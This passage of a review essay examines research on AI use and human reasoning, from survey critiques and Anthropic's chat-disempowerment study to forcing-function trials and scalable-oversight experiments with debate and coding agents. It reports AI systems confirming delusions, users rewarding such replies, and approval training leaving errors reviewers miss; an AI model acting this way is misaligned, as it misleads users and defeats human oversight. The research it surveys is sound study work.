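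Gerlich also concluded that cognitive offloading explains much of the link. Each extra unit of AI use went with a critical thinking score 0.42 units lower, and the analysis attributed 0.25 of those 0.42 units to offloading. But the analysis assumes that AI use causes offloading, which then weakens thinking. Gerlich measured everything in a single survey, so the data can't test that order.

The paper also gives two different sets of correlations for what appear to be the same measures, without explaining why:

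| Correlation between | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

If the 0.89 figure is right, the questions about AI use and offloading measured almost the same thing, so treating one as the cause of the other makes little sense.

In a *Correction* (2025), Gerlich replaced a table on "deep thinking activities" that had duplicated the table on critical thinking scores, and stated that the conclusions were unaffected. The figures for education and gender are still the same in both tables, although the tables should describe different outcomes. Gerlich also writes that the critical thinking table shows a strong effect of AI use, but that table has no row for AI use. These inconsistencies make the paper poor evidence for the size of the correlation.

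### Three explanations for the same gap

Even a perfectly measured correlation would not show what caused it. Suppose heavy AI users average 55 points on a reasoning test and light users average 65. AI may have weakened the heavy users' thinking, so that they would have averaged 65 without it. Or they may already have averaged 55 before they used AI, and turned to it because they found reasoning hard.

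Age could also produce the whole gap. Suppose younger people average 50 points and older people 70, whether or not they use AI. If 75 of the heavy users are young and only 25 of the light users are, the averages come out as follows:

heavy users = 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70 = 55

light users = 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 70 = 65

Comparing people of the same age would make this gap disappear. In Gerlich's survey, younger people used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking. The main regression adjusts for education but does not list age among its predictors. In the same regression, people who relied more on AI for decisions scored higher on critical thinking after adjusting for their other answers. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI use simply lowers critical thinking, though it may only mean that the AI questions overlap too much to separate their effects.

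Experiments offer some support for the first two explanations. Bastani and colleagues gave randomly chosen students an ordinary chatbot, and those students later did worse on an exam. Wu and colleagues found that people who did worse at the start asked for AI help more often. The explanations could all be partly true, and a single survey can't measure how much each contributes.

Testing people's reasoning directly would avoid some of the problems of self-report, but it wouldn't by itself show whether AI had changed how they reason. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning questions to 22 people. Those who said AI had reduced their patience tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36). With so few people, the true correlation could easily be zero. Even if it isn't, people who have always been impatient with puzzles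 might blame AI for their impatience.

### The opposite correlation in older adults

In a meta-analysis of 57 studies, Benge and Scullin (2025) linked technology use to less cognitive impairment in older adults. According to Margondai and colleagues, this supports the idea of a "technological reserve", in which using technology helps protect the mind, over "digital dementia", in which technology damages it.

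The same three explanations apply in the opposite direction. Learning to use a computer may keep people mentally active, people whose memory is failing may give up their devices, or wealth and education may make people both healthier and more likely to own a computer. If Gerlich's correlation proved that AI harms thinking, this one would also prove that technology protects it. The two findings don't strictly conflict, because a 75-year-old reading email is doing something very different from a 20-year-old asking a chatbot to write an essay.

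### A million and a half conversations

Chat records don't depend on users' memories. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. One AI model filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Another rated the rest for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", from none to severe.

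| Kind | Moderate | Severe | Conversations studied at these two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 7,200 |
| Value judgments | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands over moral judgment | 7,883 |
| Actions | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions across areas of life | 13,172 |

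If these are all the conversations that reached those levels, they make up about 0.5%, 0.5% and 0.9% of the total. Severe cases were much rarer, and the most common kind, false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300. The false-belief category is also based mainly on what the AI does, so it doesn't measure how often users hand over judgments of fact.

Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. In the relationship conversations, some users asked what to write to a partner, accepted the exact wording and came back for the next message. Users who asked for moral verdicts rarely challenged the answers.

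The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "mild" and "moderate" as a match. Sharma and colleagues say the rates are not precise.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users had apparently acted against their own values, often by sending a message the AI had drafted. They later regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Both figures are probably too low, since someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

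### A rising trend and high ratings

To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025. A shift toward personal topics can't fully explain the rise, because rates also rose within the highest-risk topics.

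However, the users who left ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer people have reason to complain about broken code, so personal conversations could make up more of the rated sample even if they are no more common overall. The rise roughly coincided with new Claude releases, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

For all three kinds, users gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs up more often than average, which matters for developers who train AI on user ratings. Conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs also had above-average ratings, which makes sense if the users hadn't noticed the errors. Ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, partly because those signs often included regret.

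The high ratings don't prove that people like being told what to think, because users rated whole conversations and may have been pleased that the advice was good. Nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that asked them to work out their own view.

### Thinking that leaves no record

These categories miss most of what researchers mean by crowding out. A student who pastes in the widgets puzzle and copies the answer would probably count as "none", because the task is low-stakes and the answer is true. The first filter might exclude a programmer who accepts code without reading it. So the low rates are not evidence that people rarely skip thinking. A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage*, a LessWrong post about the study, suggests that most conversations might even involve good advice that slowly weakens people's habit of deciding for themselves. The study can't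 confirm or rule that out.

The ratings can also wrongly count careful thought as surrender to the AI. Suppose Lena and Paul each ask a chatbot whether to leave their partner, read the same reply and answer "you're right". Their transcripts are identical, even though Lena has talked to friends about it for six months and wants a last opinion, while Paul first thought of it that morning. Paul might also spend the next two weeks reconsidering, and the transcript wouldn't record that either.

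Anthropic writes that in the vast majority of cases, AI's influence on personal matters is helpful and often empowering. This may be true, but the transcripts are no better as evidence of benefit than of harm, since they seldom show what happened next. Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users and following them across several conversations. Interviews could recover some of Lena's six months of thinking, though they would again depend on what people remember and are willing to report.

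## Trials of designs meant to keep users thinking

Experiments can test whether users would think harder if a chatbot replied differently, which chat records can't show. Researchers give people the same AI advice but randomly vary how it is delivered. If a small change, such as a short delay, gets people to think as much as they would have alone, then the loss of deliberation comes from how answers are delivered, not from AI help itself.

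A design can make people reject more wrong answers just by making them suspicious of the AI, so a fair trial has to measure how often they reject right answers too. It should also measure how much time the design takes and what users think of it, because people will switch off a feature that annoys them.

### Answering first, waiting and asking

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick acceptance of an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on the first one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) was an early test of these features with AI advice. In the 2021 study, 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient they thought was highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of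 the time.

Some people saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others got one of three forcing designs: they answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or had to click a button to see it. The results for picking out the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
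| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |
| Right on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When people saw the AI's suggestion immediately, its errors lowered their accuracy by 41 percentage points. The forcing designs reduced that loss by 19 points, which is good evidence that the way suggestions are presented causes part of it. People who stopped following the AI's errors mostly found the right ingredient instead of making a different mistake, so the gain doesn't seem to come from suspicion of the AI alone.

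But overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, the averages imply that people correctly answered about 72% of the questions the AI got right with immediate suggestions, and 67% with forcing. This difference is a rough estimate and may be due to chance. If it is real, forcing would reduce overall accuracy with a better AI. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, the same behavior would give an overall accuracy of about 69% with immediate suggestions and 65% with forcing.

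The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. Answering first does make people consider the question before they see the advice.

People found the forcing designs more complex. They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but both of those differences could be due to chance. Across all the designs, people caught the AI's errors best with the ones they liked and trusted least.

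Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. This was true for the complete answer, which included the best replacement, but for the ingredient alone the gains were similar, at 21 points for people who enjoy such thinking and 17 for the rest. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

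### Warnings, highlighting and implied answers

Bo and colleagues (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three changes to the advice with 400 people. Everyone answered two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o that was right half the time, and answered again. One version added a reminder to verify the information. Another highlighted words the model had assigned a low probability. A third gave arguments for an answer without stating it. The rates below cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer.

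| Version of the advice | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | Time spent on the advice | Rated helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 44% | 34% | Shortest | Highest |
| Reminder to verify | 56% | 29% | About the same | Lower |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% | Longer | Lower |
| Answer only implied | 63% | 42% | Longest | Lower |

Highlighting raised the rejection of wrong advice by 18 points and of right advice by 14, so most of its effect looks like general distrust. Only the reminder led people to reject wrong advice more often and right advice less often. None of the changes significantly improved final accuracy. People had initially answered 36% of the questions correctly, so many who rejected wrong advice kept their own wrong answer.

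The reminder did not clearly improve the same participants' use of advice when they estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. With the implied version, which left out the last step of the calculation, the share of people who moved at all toward good advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored bad advice rose from 15% to 43%. They mostly just used the advice less, and they spent nearly twice as long on it relative to their first estimate.

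The reminder's success is surprising because a review by Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one study they cite, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons, so their result for the reminder may be due to chance. The reminder may also have worked because it was new to participants, who each saw it only four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day soon stops noticing such a reminder.

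More specific cues seem to work better. Blanchard and colleagues report that people relied less on wrong answers when sources were cited or when they could notice inconsistencies. Telling people where an AI tends to fail helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. The cost-benefit account can explain this pattern, because a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it seem complete.

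*AI Watchdog* describes an experiment in which people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they saw part of its solution than when they saw no explanation. Showing the complete solution reduced this reliance further, perhaps because it gave people more to check.

### Questioning an AI's plan

Many AI systems now list their planned steps before writing a report or a program. Users can check the plan and catch a misunderstanding early, or they can approve it without much thought. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether forcing questions, which are meant to make users think, help. They showed 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews. Three of the plans had a planted flaw: an incorrect step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps.

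Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, went through one of four procedures, rated it again and wrote feedback:

| Group | People | What they did between the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 60 | Clicked "Proceed" |
| Assumptions | 45 | Identified an assumption behind at least one step |
| What-if | 50 | Chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed |
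| Both | 59 | Answered the assumptions question, then the what-if question |

The researchers counted accepting a flawed plan as overreliance and rejecting a sound one as underreliance. The assumptions group had the lowest rate of overreliance and the what-if group the highest, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the main comparison doesn't show that either question is better than none. The assumptions group also rejected the fewest sound plans, so there is no sign that its question merely made people suspicious.

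An appendix appears to contradict these results. After adjusting for differences between people and tasks, it reports accuracy of 33% for the assumptions group, 42% for the group given both questions, 52% for the control group and 58% for the what-if group, which is exactly the reverse of the order in the main results. It also reports higher accuracy on flawed plans than on sound ones, where the main results show the opposite. The most likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis counted errors as correct answers. If so, the error rate was 52% in the control group and 33% with the assumptions question, which would be much stronger evidence for the question than the main comparison. But the appendix gives conflicting significance tests for that difference, so it can't settle whether the question helped.

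Even if the assumptions question works, the reason is unclear. GPT-4o wrote possible assumptions for each step that participants could choose from, whereas the what-if questions followed a fixed template. The assumptions group may have done better because it got extra information about the plan, not because examining assumptions is a better way to think.

Overall workload did not differ significantly between the groups. People found the assumptions question less mentally demanding than the two questions together, but rated the combination more helpful than either question alone. The combination did not significantly reduce overreliance, so users' ratings are a poor guide to what works. In separate interviews, 12 people tried each question and the control version. Six preferred the assumptions question, four preferred the what-if question, and one preferred no question.

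Trust in AI was similar across the groups at the start. Ghosh and colleagues treated changes in the readiness ratings as a sign that people had reconsidered their trust. The assumptions group changed its ratings most often, but its difference from the control group was significant only before adjustment. A changed rating is weak evidence of better judgment, since people can change their minds for the worse.

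### Questions and hints in place of answers

All these designs still provide advice or a finished draft. An assistant can instead ask what the user has tried, or give a hint. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people as teachers of programming, mathematics and brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often, and tended to give complete solutions where people gave targeted hints.

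*HelpCoach* (2026) describes a tool that encourages users to choose the kind of help they need. Participants rated it better than a baseline tool at helping them choose what to ask about, and most did not find it distracting. One said it could step in when they "vibe code too much", meaning they let AI write code they don't really understand. These ratings suggest that people might accept such a tool, but they don't show whether people learn more with it.

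Evidence on learning is mixed. In the school trial by Bastani and colleagues, students whose chatbot gave only hints did about as well on the exam as students without AI. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people who put more independent effort into logic puzzles improved more. After accounting for that effort and initial ability, the researchers found that how often people asked for help made no difference. They did not randomly assign effort, but the finding suggests that a tool that only reduces requests for help may not protect learning.

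### When an assistant should stay silent

An assistant could also decide for itself when to help. Steyvers and Mayer (2025), in *When not to help*, model this decision mathematically. At each step, the user faces a familiar or an unfamiliar situation. In the main simulation, users working alone are always right in familiar situations and right 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The AI's advice is always right, but users follow it only with a certain probability, which the model calls engagement:

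chance of being right with advice = engagement + (1 − engagement) × accuracy alone

Engagement changes with experience. It falls by 30% when the user gets advice but would have been right without it. When advice prevents a mistake, or when the user makes one, engagement rises by 30% of the gap between its current level and 100%. It doesn't change when the assistant gives no advice and the user is right.

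Suppose a user starts with full engagement and gets advice in five familiar situations. Engagement falls to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. In the next unfamiliar situation, the user has a 42% chance of being right with advice (0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3). If the assistant had given no advice in the familiar situations, the chance would be 100%.

The assistant plans ahead and estimates engagement from the user's decisions, since it can't observe engagement directly. In the example Steyvers and Mayer highlight, users reach 91% accuracy with this planning assistant, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Those figures seem to come from a single run of 100 decisions. Without advice, users should average 65%, because half the situations are familiar, and they do in a second set of simulations with the same settings. There, the planning assistant leads constant advice by only 3 points (87% against 84%). The lead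 disappears if users are right only 80% of the time in familiar situations, because the best policy is then to advise every time.

The model has some experimental motivation. Mayer's *Please Don't Turn Me Off* notes that people routinely switch off unsolicited advice, and *A Cognitive Framework for Strategic AI Communication* (Mayer and Steyvers, 2025) describes an experiment on this with 198 people and a deliberately annoying assistant. But the model is about keeping users willing to follow the AI, which is a different problem from crowding out. Its advice is never wrong, so complete deference is ideal, and users' own ability stays the same however much they practice. A model meant to protect deliberation would need to include an AI that can make mistakes, unaided ability that grows with practice, and an objective that counts that ability as well as the current decision.

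### Should designers build in friction?

In *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026) propose having several AI systems disagree openly, with one acting as devil's advocate, and leaving the user to decide. They think fluent answers satisfy users' desire for a conclusion before users have examined the question. Their argument is theoretical, and they have not tested the design. Conflicting arguments might make users think, but users might also just pick the one that sounds best.

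Liu and colleagues expect measures aimed at users, including usage limits and assistants that ask questions, to be mere "band-aids" because users will still be tempted to ask for an answer. They want developers to train AI systems for users' long-term competence as well as their immediate satisfaction, as a good mentor knows when not to help. Their experiments don't test this claim, since their chatbot always gave complete answers on request. They also say it is still unknown whether an assistant that asks questions could avoid the harm they found.

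de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, gives more specific reasons to doubt that friction will last. People may learn to click through a repeated prompt without thinking, or come to reflect only when a prompt tells them to. Experienced professionals may find it tedious. Employers who measure output have little reason to pay for slower decisions, especially if a competing tool gives the same answers without the delay.

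Users who want an answer can also get around an AI trained to hold back by opening another chatbot. Training has one clear advantage over a fixed prompt, because the assistant could learn to ask questions of a student practicing fractions and give a direct answer to someone splitting a bill. But it would have to tell the two apart, and a wrong guess would either waste the user's time or take away useful practice.

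The trials of forcing functions can't settle the dispute. Buçinca, Bo, Ghosh and their colleagues all measured decisions that people made while they could see the AI's advice. None of them later tested people without AI, so their results don't show whether forcing functions preserve any skill, or whether people would still check answers once the prompts were gone.

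## Experiments with human judges of AI output

Developers who train AI systems face much the same problem as chatbot designers. They ask people to judge an AI system's work, often with help from another AI system, and a judge who reads the AI's conclusion may accept it without thinking. Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems more capable than their supervisors, only works if judges think about the AI's conclusions before accepting them.

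The judge's task depends on the method. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which is right. In critique, an AI system points out possible flaws in a piece of work, and the judge decides which are real. In assisted rating, the judge scores an answer, for example as accurate or inaccurate, while an AI assistant looks up evidence or suggests a score. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind acknowledges that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could cancel the benefit of having a person involved.

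### How deferring hides errors

Suppose an AI system gets 90% of two-option questions right. A judge who thinks about a question is right 70% of the time, but defers to the AI on 80% of questions and thinks only about the rest:

accuracy of the judge's labels = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 86%

share of the AI's errors caught = 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%

The table compares this judge with one who thinks every time and one who never does.

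| | Always thinks | Defers 80% of the time | Always defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that are correct | 70% | 86% | 90% |
| AI errors caught | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| Right AI answers overturned | 30% | 6% | 0% |
| Chance that the AI is right when the judge agrees | 95% | 91% | 90% |

Deferring makes the labels more accurate, but it removes most of the judge's value as an independent check. That check is the reason to pay a judge, since a developer who only wanted accurate labels could use the AI's answers directly. Without a judge, the developer knows that each answer has a 90% chance of being right. Agreement from a judge who always thinks raises that to 95%, while agreement from the deferring judge barely changes it.

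The developer could also send every disagreement to a slower, better-informed reviewer. Out of 100 answers, the judge who always thinks would send 34, including seven of the AI's ten errors. The deferring judge would send about seven, including one or two of the errors.

The calculation assumes that the judge defers equally often on right and wrong answers, and that the judge's errors are independent of the AI's. The second assumption may be too optimistic, because *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training an AI on human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to notice. If a judge who thinks through every question catches only 40% of the AI's errors, deferring 80% of the time would reduce that to 8%.

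### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

An influential experiment seemed to show that people can supervise an AI system just by talking with it. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) had people chat with a language model before answering difficult questions. These people did better than both the model alone and people without it. Bowman and colleagues suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

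In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) examined the transcripts. On questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model, and suggest that people often answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others.

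A person who answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. The person answers 40 correctly and gets 42 of the other 60 right by copying the model, for a total of 82. But they haven't caught any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't already answer. On harder questions, where they know none of the answers, their score would fall to the model's 70 and they would provide no check on it.

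The transcripts are only suggestive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers, whatever strategy people use. The number of messages did not predict accuracy on a second set of questions about stories too long to read in the five minutes allowed. Few people could have known those answers in advance, so this result fits that explanation too.

Recchia and colleagues then ran a preliminary experiment in which 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult two-option questions. The model alone got 75% right, while people who had chatted with it got 69% (*p* = 0.003). Those who also read the model's arguments for both answers got 73%. Neither group did better than they would have by always accepting the model's answer.

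### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

For their main study, Recchia and colleagues recruited more committed people and gave them time to check. The 106 British freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer and estimated again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without AI, and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the researchers told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

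Half the participants also got research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. People with the suggestions got 73% right and people without them got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the first of two waves of participants, the group with suggestions did significantly worse. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

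After roughly 16 hours of research per person, both groups did about as well as they would have by copying GPT-4. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. But people who weigh evidence well should, on average, become less sure of a false answer as they learn more. Many participants seem to have counted an answer as supported when they found nothing that contradicted it. One wrote about a legal question, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

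Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that fits what one already believes. Only 12 of the 48 AI answers were wrong, so a few questions with misleading sources could have had a large effect on the result. Still, it suggests that judges can fail even when they think hard. These judges put in a lot of effort but often lacked the knowledge to tell a sound legal argument from an unsound one.

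The researchers tested simple methods on two-option questions, and they say their null results reveal little about scalable oversight in general. Debates with several rounds might work better, and the bias might be weaker among experts or on questions that are easier to check. They recommend comparing any new method with "open consultancy", in which an AI system argues for the answer it chose itself, as an ordinary chatbot does. They knew of no published test in which a method had beaten that baseline with human judges and a leading model.

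### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) beat the deference baseline in experiments at Google DeepMind, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Human raters judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for the average human rater.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%. The researchers chose a cutoff that worked well on these same sentences, so accuracy would probably be slightly lower on new ones.

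They next tested whether the fact-checker could help raters with those 280 sentences, even though it was worse at them than the raters were. Separate groups of about 70 people saw different parts of its work:

| What raters saw | Effect when the AI's verdict was right | Effect when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and selected quotes | Helped | No significant effect |
| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | Helped | Harmed |
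| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Verdict only | Helped | No significant effect |
| Search results only | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Only the selected quotes, shown with the search results, significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict, which raters did not see, was right, their accuracy was 71.3% without help and 79.3% with the quotes. When the verdict was wrong, it was 61.5% without help and 64.0% with the quotes. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly, but lowered it on the others, which canceled out the benefit.

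The simplest explanation is that raters weigh the evidence themselves when they see quotes, but are more inclined to accept a verdict that comes with reasons. The experiments measured accuracy, not how raters reached their decisions, so they don't prove that a verdict crowded out thinking. The opposing arguments made no difference in either case, possibly because raters ignored them.

In a further round, combining the votes of raters who saw the quotes with the AI's confident verdicts brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of this gain probably came from practice, since people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, the average rater without help got 82.7% of all the sentences right, up from 75.1%, and combining unaided votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotes no longer helped on the 280 sentences, and showing everything, including the verdict and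 confidence, made raters less accurate, which suggests that assistance that helps beginners can hinder experienced raters.

### Debates that improved judgment

The DeepMind experiment had only one round of opposing arguments, but two experiments with longer debates found gains. In the first, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were skeptical. Two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, citing sources, and the judges could question them.

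Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. In the comparison condition, consultancy, a single AI system argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, and accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges were also better calibrated after debates. Those with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the AI argues for a wrong answer about half the time. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a more reliable consultant. Judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If they behaved the same way with a consultant that was right 90% of the time:

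accuracy with the consultant = 0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 79%

That is better than the 70% they reached with debate. A consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would produce more accurate labels than debate did. But judges would catch only 37% of its errors, and perhaps fewer once they learned how reliable it was. With debate, they would catch about 70%, assuming they judge equally well whichever side is right. This is the same trade-off as in the deferring-judge example, and it suggests that debate is more useful for finding errors than for producing labels.

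In the second experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-expert judges read debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance.

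The debate group's final score is less impressive than its gain. The group began below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because the researchers made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. It finished less than 8 points above guessing and 9 points above the consultancy group. With fewer than 100 people in each group, both gaps could be due to chance.

Combining judges' votes worked better. When the researchers counted the votes of small groups and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further. In a pooled sample, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when they were at least 85% confident after the debate. A developer could therefore keep the confident judgments and send the rest for further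 review.

AI judges gained less consistently from debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may be due to chance. Even before the debates, both were far more accurate than the human judges. On questions like these, human judgment can add little accuracy, so its main value would have to be its independence.

Earlier debate experiments had mixed results, according to Carro and colleagues' review. Debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see, but it didn't help consistently in other cases.

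### Supervising an agent's work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and returns finished work, so the judge also has to decide what to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and in two it had a "silent" error that the check missed. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

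People fixed 27.8% of the silent errors in the first three tasks and 51.4% in the last three. Between the halves they saw how their programs had done, which may have made them more careful, but they had also had more practice by then. They had rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 silent errors they missed (79%). They were about as confident when they missed an error as when they fixed it.

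The time people spent was a better sign of whether they fixed the silent error. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the difference is the time it takes to fix an error. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which fits with stopping to read and think. Counting a supervisor's clicks and messages could therefore be misleading.

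A visible failure may have made people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed half of the silent errors that came right after a failed check, but only one of the 11 that had a correct task in between. These numbers are very small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

This experiment shows that people can feel sure of work they haven't checked well enough, even when they know the automatic check is incomplete. It can't measure how much checking the agent crowded out, because no group wrote the programs without an agent, and some people who missed an error might have made the same mistake in their own code.

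### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that using AI agents gradually destroys the abilities needed to supervise them. An agent produces plans, tool commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. They also get less practice at judging evidence and solving problems because the agent does the work, so they are poorly prepared to step in when it eventually makes a serious mistake. The paper adds that experts also rely too much on AI, especially just outside their specialty, as when an experienced programmer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar language.

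The results on silent errors give some support to the first part of this argument, which concerns attention. The claim that skills decline has weaker support. Mitchell and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the brain-recording study by Kosmyna and colleagues, which doesn't establish any loss of ability. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who often used agents didn't miss more silent errors than other participants, as they should have if using agents quickly wore down oversight skills. But 36 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and frequent users may have been better programmers to begin with.

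The DeepMind raters improved with practice, which also suggests that oversight doesn't have to erode skill. But they checked sentences themselves, often without assistance, and someone who mainly clicks "approve" gets little of that practice.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a Cognitive Integrity Threshold, the minimum understanding of a task that a person working with AI must keep for their oversight to remain meaningful. The person has to be able to verify the AI's work, reconstruct the reasoning behind it, and recognize when the system is outside the conditions it can handle. A programmer, for example, would need to know what must always be true in the program and how it might fail, but wouldn't need to memorize the language's syntax.

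This differs from automation bias because a person could question every recommendation and still lack the understanding to repair a failure. It also differs from deskilling, since someone could lose speed at manual work and still supervise well. Lin and colleagues think the danger remains even when AI is highly accurate, because rare failures give people few chances to notice what they no longer understand.

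Lin and colleagues also claim that oversight tends to collapse below the threshold instead of declining gradually. They offer no measurements, and the limited evidence suggests a more gradual decline. In the coding experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the silent errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the tasks did not involve the kind of emergency that Lin and colleagues have in mind. The idea of a minimum is useful even without a sharp threshold, because an employer could test whether supervisors can diagnose a failure unaided.

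### Where human judgment still adds information

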